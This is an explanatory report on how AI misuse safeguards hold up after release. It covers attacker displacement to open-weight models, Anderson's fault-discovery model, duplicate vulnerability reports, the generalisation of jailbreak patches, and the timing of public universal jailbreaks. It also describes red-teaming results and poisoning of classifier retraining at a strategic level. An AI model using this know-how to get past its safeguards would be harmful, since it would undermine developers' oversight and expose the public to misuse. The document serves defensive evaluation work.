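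The study also compares whole populations of messages from month to month without following individuals, so a stable average could hide some people leaving and others taking their place. Toxicity is a poor measure of harm because an insulting answer scores high, while working instructions for a cyberattack may not. The team also cautions that researchers could develop more complex jailbreaks that ordinary people then copy.

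### Does safety depend on the least protected model?

If attackers can always switch, strong controls on one model may seem pointless. The usual example of an easy alternative is an open-weight model. Its users can leave out the developer's classifiers and train away its refusals, and the developer can't take back the copies they have downloaded. The argument needs four premises:

1. Some poorly protected model can do the harmful task.
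2. Attackers can get access to it.
3. Attackers whom a better-protected model blocks will switch to it.
4. It will serve them as well as the protected model would have.

If all four are true, displacement is 100% and the controls on the better-protected model prevent nothing.

An attacker blocked by one model can switch to a poorly protected one if it can do the task. Many models can write a convincing phishing email. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same minor software flaws. But open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so attackers may have no substitute for the newest abilities for some months. If misuse of such an ability would cost $10 million a month and a substitute appears after six months, a control that blocks all of it prevents $60 million of harm, even if every attacker switches afterwards.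 Defenders can also use those months to repair the flaws the model can find.

Getting access to a model is seldom hard. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, but hosting companies rent out access to them cheaply. The least protected capable model may even be a closed one, since FAR.AI spent an average of $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

Field evidence bears most directly on the claim that blocked attackers will switch, and it is mixed. Burglars often give up, while terrorists seem to have moved much of their effort to other kinds of attack. The share of attackers who switch may also be a poor guide to the share of harm that moves with them. Suppose 80 casual attackers would do 20% of the harm and 20 committed ones would do the other 80%. If a quarter of the casual attackers and all the committed ones switch, they make up only 40% of the attackers but account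 for 85% of the harm.

How much of that harm reappears depends on how well the substitute works:

displacement = share of the prevented harm due to attackers who switch × success with the substitute relative to the original

If the substitute gives these attackers half their former chance of success, displacement is 0.85 × 0.5, or about 43%, and the control still prevents 57% of the harm it appears to prevent. Once an open-weight model catches up on the task, the 0.5 rises to 1 and the control prevents only 15% of that harm. The developer's measurements would look the same in both cases, because the change happens on a model the developer doesn't run.

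## How protection changes after release

A pre-release test measures one version of a control against the people and tools available at the time. After release, more people look for bypasses, those who find one can share it, and attack tools improve. The developer also patches the weaknesses it learns about. The test's estimate of how much the control reduces risk can therefore become too high or too low within months.

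The number of people searching by itself greatly affects how soon a weakness is found. Suppose a control has one weakness that takes an average of 10,000 hours of searching to find. A red team that works for 3,000 hours has a 26% chance of finding it. If 1,000 users then each search for an hour a week, the chance that at least one finds it is 63% after ten weeks and over 99% after a year. Clymer and colleagues point out that the finder need not be an attacker. If a hobbyist publishes a jailbreak for fun, attackers can use it too.

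### A million faults

Patching keeps up with attackers only if the developer finds the same weaknesses they do. The computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that this is unlikely in a large program. He supposed that Windows 2000 had a million faults, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. A tester would then find one about every 1,000 hours. An attacker who can spare 1,000 hours a year would expect to find one fault, while a defender with 10 million hours would find about 10,000 of the million.

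The defender's chance of having found any particular fault after T hours is

1 − e^(−T / 1,000,000,000)

In 10 million hours, the defender finds about 1% of the faults. The attacker's fault therefore has a 99% chance of still being open, even though the defender has worked 10,000 times as long as the attacker. Anderson's paper gives 100,000 faults and 10%, but finding that many would take 100 million hours, ten times what he assumes. After ten years, the defender has fixed about 95,000 faults but missed about nine of the ten that the attacker has found.

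Anderson considered three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. If only 1% of the faults affect security, the attacker needs 100 times as much testing, but that is still far less than the defender does. The developer could make the critical part of the program small enough to check completely. A single fix, such as a new compiler, might also remove a whole class of faults.

The 1% also depends on every fault being equally hard to find. Suppose instead that there are 500 easy faults, which take a million hours each to find, and 500,000 hard ones, which take a billion. The attacker still finds a fault about every 1,000 hours, and it is equally likely to be easy or hard. In 10 million hours, the defender almost certainly finds all the easy faults and about 1% of the hard ones. The chance that the defender has found the attacker's fault therefore rises from 1% to about 50%. Patching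 these faults also increases the time the attacker needs to find another from about 1,000 hours to about 2,000. In Anderson's version, fixing 10,000 faults lengthens the attacker's search by only 1%.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers can check the assumption by counting how often people working separately find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that had no public patch. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the collection. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. If every flaw had the same constant chance of discovery, a quarter of the exploits would have lasted less than 2.0 years and a quarter more than 9.6. The actual figures were 1.5 and 9.5, so Anderson's assumption fits this collection fairly well.

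It fits much worse for flaws that people report to software developers. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four projects and found that at least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate ranged from 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. For Android, 13.9% of flaws had a second report within a month of the first. If all the flaws were equally hard to find and people searched at a steady rate, only about 2% would have had a second report that soon. Some flaws must be much easier to find than others, or become easy to find when a new tool appears. However, second reports also cluster early partly because people have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is out.

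Ablon and Bogart suggest that their rate is lower because people who build exploits for private use look for different flaws and use different methods. If so, frequent duplicate reports in a bounty programme show that friendly researchers find the same flaws as each other, but are weaker evidence that a determined attacker would find them too.

AI tools seem to be making duplicate bug reports more common. Linux kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years (quoted in Willison, 2026). It now happened daily that different people reported the same bug, which "never happened before". Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, blamed the duplicates on people "finding the same things with the same tools" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*).

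Even so, one AI search doesn't find everything that another does. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave models source files containing flaws that AI systems had already discovered. Over repeated runs, the models could find most of the flaws again, but no single run found most of them. Four runs found about 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one run, and dividing the runs among different models found even more. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), each model was given the right file, but GPT-5.5 found only two of six flaws linked to Claude Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, a developer that searches with the same tools as its attackers has better odds than Anderson's defender, though it loses some of that advantage when an attacker gets a better model or pays for more runs.

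### Whether a patch generalises

Developers can patch a hosted AI model faster than most software, because its classifiers run on the developers' servers and an update reaches every user at once. *Aftershock* (2026) found that fixes to the Linux kernel took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, though it covered only eight cases. Retraining a classifier on one jailbreak may also block similar ones, in which case it would remove a whole class of faults, as Anderson hoped fixes would.

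How far each patch generalises has a large effect on protection over time. Suppose attackers need 100 hours to find a jailbreak. If there are 1,000 equally hard jailbreaks and each patch removes one, the search takes 101 hours after ten patches. If each patch instead removes half of the remaining opportunities, the search takes more than 100,000 hours. A developer can tell which case is closer by recording how long its red team takes to find a new jailbreak after each patch.

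Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, directly measured how well a filter retrained on known attacks blocks new ones. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write 1,000 variations per strategy, and retrained a filter on the results. New attacks using the same strategies became more than 240 times less likely to succeed, and altered versions that the filter had never seen became more than 15 times less likely to succeed. Retraining on the original examples alone left an average success rate of 12%, and adding the variations cut it to about 1.3%. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. A simpler defence, which looked for telltale patterns in the text, also did well against the original strategies but lost much more of its effectiveness against the altered versions than the filter did.

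The 15-fold figure is more relevant to attackers who respond to a patch, but it still comes from a static test. Peng and colleagues chose the alterations in advance, such as misspelling words or using a different code. Nobody studied the retrained filter's refusals to find a way round it, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often than the attacks in the test.

There is less evidence from current systems. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that Anthropic reproduced an automated attack that AISI announced in February 2026, and found in a preliminary analysis that training classifiers on successful attacks may help them detect unseen ones. Anthropic's updated classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time, but that figure is little evidence of how well it blocks variants. The UK testers found universal jailbreaks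 for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, so any fixes between rounds did not eliminate them all.

None of these results shows how soon attackers produce a working variant. The closest data come from ordinary software. *X.js* (2026) examined packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, and counted how often a package that had patched one kind of flaw later had another of the same kind. In AI agents and tools, the next public warning came a median of 11 days later, and 80% came within a month. In established libraries, the gap was usually years. The later flaw may be in different code, so a second warning doesn't mean that the first patch failed. AI-assisted searching may also explain some of the speed. If jailbreaks follow a similar pattern, a developer that waits a month after a patch to test again will usually be too late.

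The patching process also needs protection. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can corrupt the retraining so that the updated classifier blocks harmless requests or misses harmful ones. The paper reports that Anthropic uses rapid response as one of its safeguards.

### When a universal jailbreak becomes public

Clymer and colleagues used their uplift model to simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak defeats all the controls on an AI assistant. Simulated attackers start at random times, and at a chosen moment the assistant starts behaving as if it had no controls. The risk rises gradually because the attackers still have to do the rest of the work. In the published example, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold. The developer has promised to repair the controls or restrict access within one month of noticing the danger, which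 leaves two months to spare.

Those two months include the time it takes to notice the jailbreak. If it circulates privately for ten weeks first, the one-month response comes too late. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start. A well-publicised jailbreak could attract many new attackers and bring the crossing forward. However, the published pseudo-code seems to mistakenly count the progress that attackers made before the jailbreak twice. If the chart came from the same code, it overstates the risk, and the true delay would be longer than three months.

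More generally, a response prevents an attack only if

time to notice + time to repair < time the attacker needs with the jailbreak

Suppose one new attacker picks up a public jailbreak every morning. The number who finish before the developer blocks it depends on both sides of this inequality:

| Time the attacker needs | Jailbreak works for 30 days | Jailbreak works for 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0 | 0 |
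| 3 days | 28 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 30 | 1 |

A one-month response is fast enough for the sixty-day attack but nearly useless against the three-day one. When harm takes only minutes, even a one-day response comes too late to stop some attackers, and a patch can't remove answers they have already saved. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument fails for fast harms and leave the problem open. Peng and colleagues similarly conclude that rapid patching suits cases in which each failure does little damage and an attacker needs many of them. Where one answer could be catastrophic, the developer has to rely on controls that hold from the first day, limits on who can use the model, or protections outside it.

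Some real responses have taken much less than a month. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, which may be quicker to fix than a classifier that fails to detect some attacks. A developer can also switch a model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, if it is willing to disrupt its customers.

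### Testing that continues after release

To start patching bypasses in time, a developer has to learn about them soon after attackers do. The hypothetical developer in the safety case keeps its red team working after release. The team can search social media and black markets, as an attacker would, and the developer buys jailbreaks priced below what a novice might pay. It retrains its controls every 24 hours. To test this patching when jailbreaks are rare, Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variants of each new jailbreak and giving each one to a different red-teamer. The developer can then see how many harmful answers each red-teamer gets before the patch stops them.

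Outsiders add to the search for bypasses through bounty programmes, like those Anthropic has run for its classifiers, and disclosure programmes, which let people report a bypass with or without payment. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre support both, partly to keep controls fit for purpose after release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But they also warn that a developer without the right arrangements might mishandle the reports it receives, according to Professional Security. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established way to report a flaw.

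Duplicate reports can help estimate how many bypasses remain undiscovered. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked. Suppose a developer's team has found 30 bypasses and outside researchers have found 20, with 12 on both lists. The outsiders found 12 of the team's 30, or 40%. If they found the same share of all bypasses, there are 20 / 0.4 = 50 in total. The two groups have found 38 different bypasses, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

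The estimate depends on the assumption that all bypasses are equally easy to find. If both groups find the easy ones, their lists overlap heavily and the estimated total is too low. The developer also has to decide when two jailbreaks count as the same, and a broad definition of "the same" lowers the estimate of how many remain. It is therefore safer to conclude that many bypasses remain when duplicates are rare than to conclude that few remain when duplicates are common.

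### An estimate with an expiry date

Clymer and colleagues require their developer to show that risk will stay below the threshold for at least the next month, because that is how long a response may take. A developer can turn this into an expiry date. Suppose its red team needs 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and its uplift model puts the risk at the threshold once that time falls to 10 hours. If better attack tools halve the time every three months, two halvings will bring it to 10 hours in six months. The developer needs one month to respond, so the estimate should expire after five:

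months until expiry = halving time × log₂(current bypass time / lowest acceptable time) − response time
= 3 × log₂(40 / 10) − 1 = 5

All these figures are invented, and the halving time would be the hardest to measure. One way is to keep an unchanged copy of the control and attack it every few months with the newest tools. Testing the patched version at the same time shows whether the patches are keeping up with new attacks.

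An expiry date allows for gradual decline, but a public jailbreak can make an estimate obsolete in an afternoon. The developer should therefore also list events that end the estimate early, such as these:

- Someone publishes a universal jailbreak, or sells one at a price that the attackers in the threat model could pay.
- The red team's bypass time falls below a level set in advance, such as 20 hours.
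- The developer changes the model or its controls, since a patch that blocks one attack may open the way to another.
- Logs or outside reports show many more attackers than the estimate assumed.
- A less protected model becomes able to do the same harmful tasks, which changes how much harm the control can prevent.

The published estimate should name the versions of the model and the control, the attackers it covers, and the date of the last test. It should also say what the developer will do, and how quickly, if one of these events occurs. If the estimate expires before anyone repeats the test, the cautious course is to assume the control no longer works and use the unprotected model's risk figure until new results arrive.
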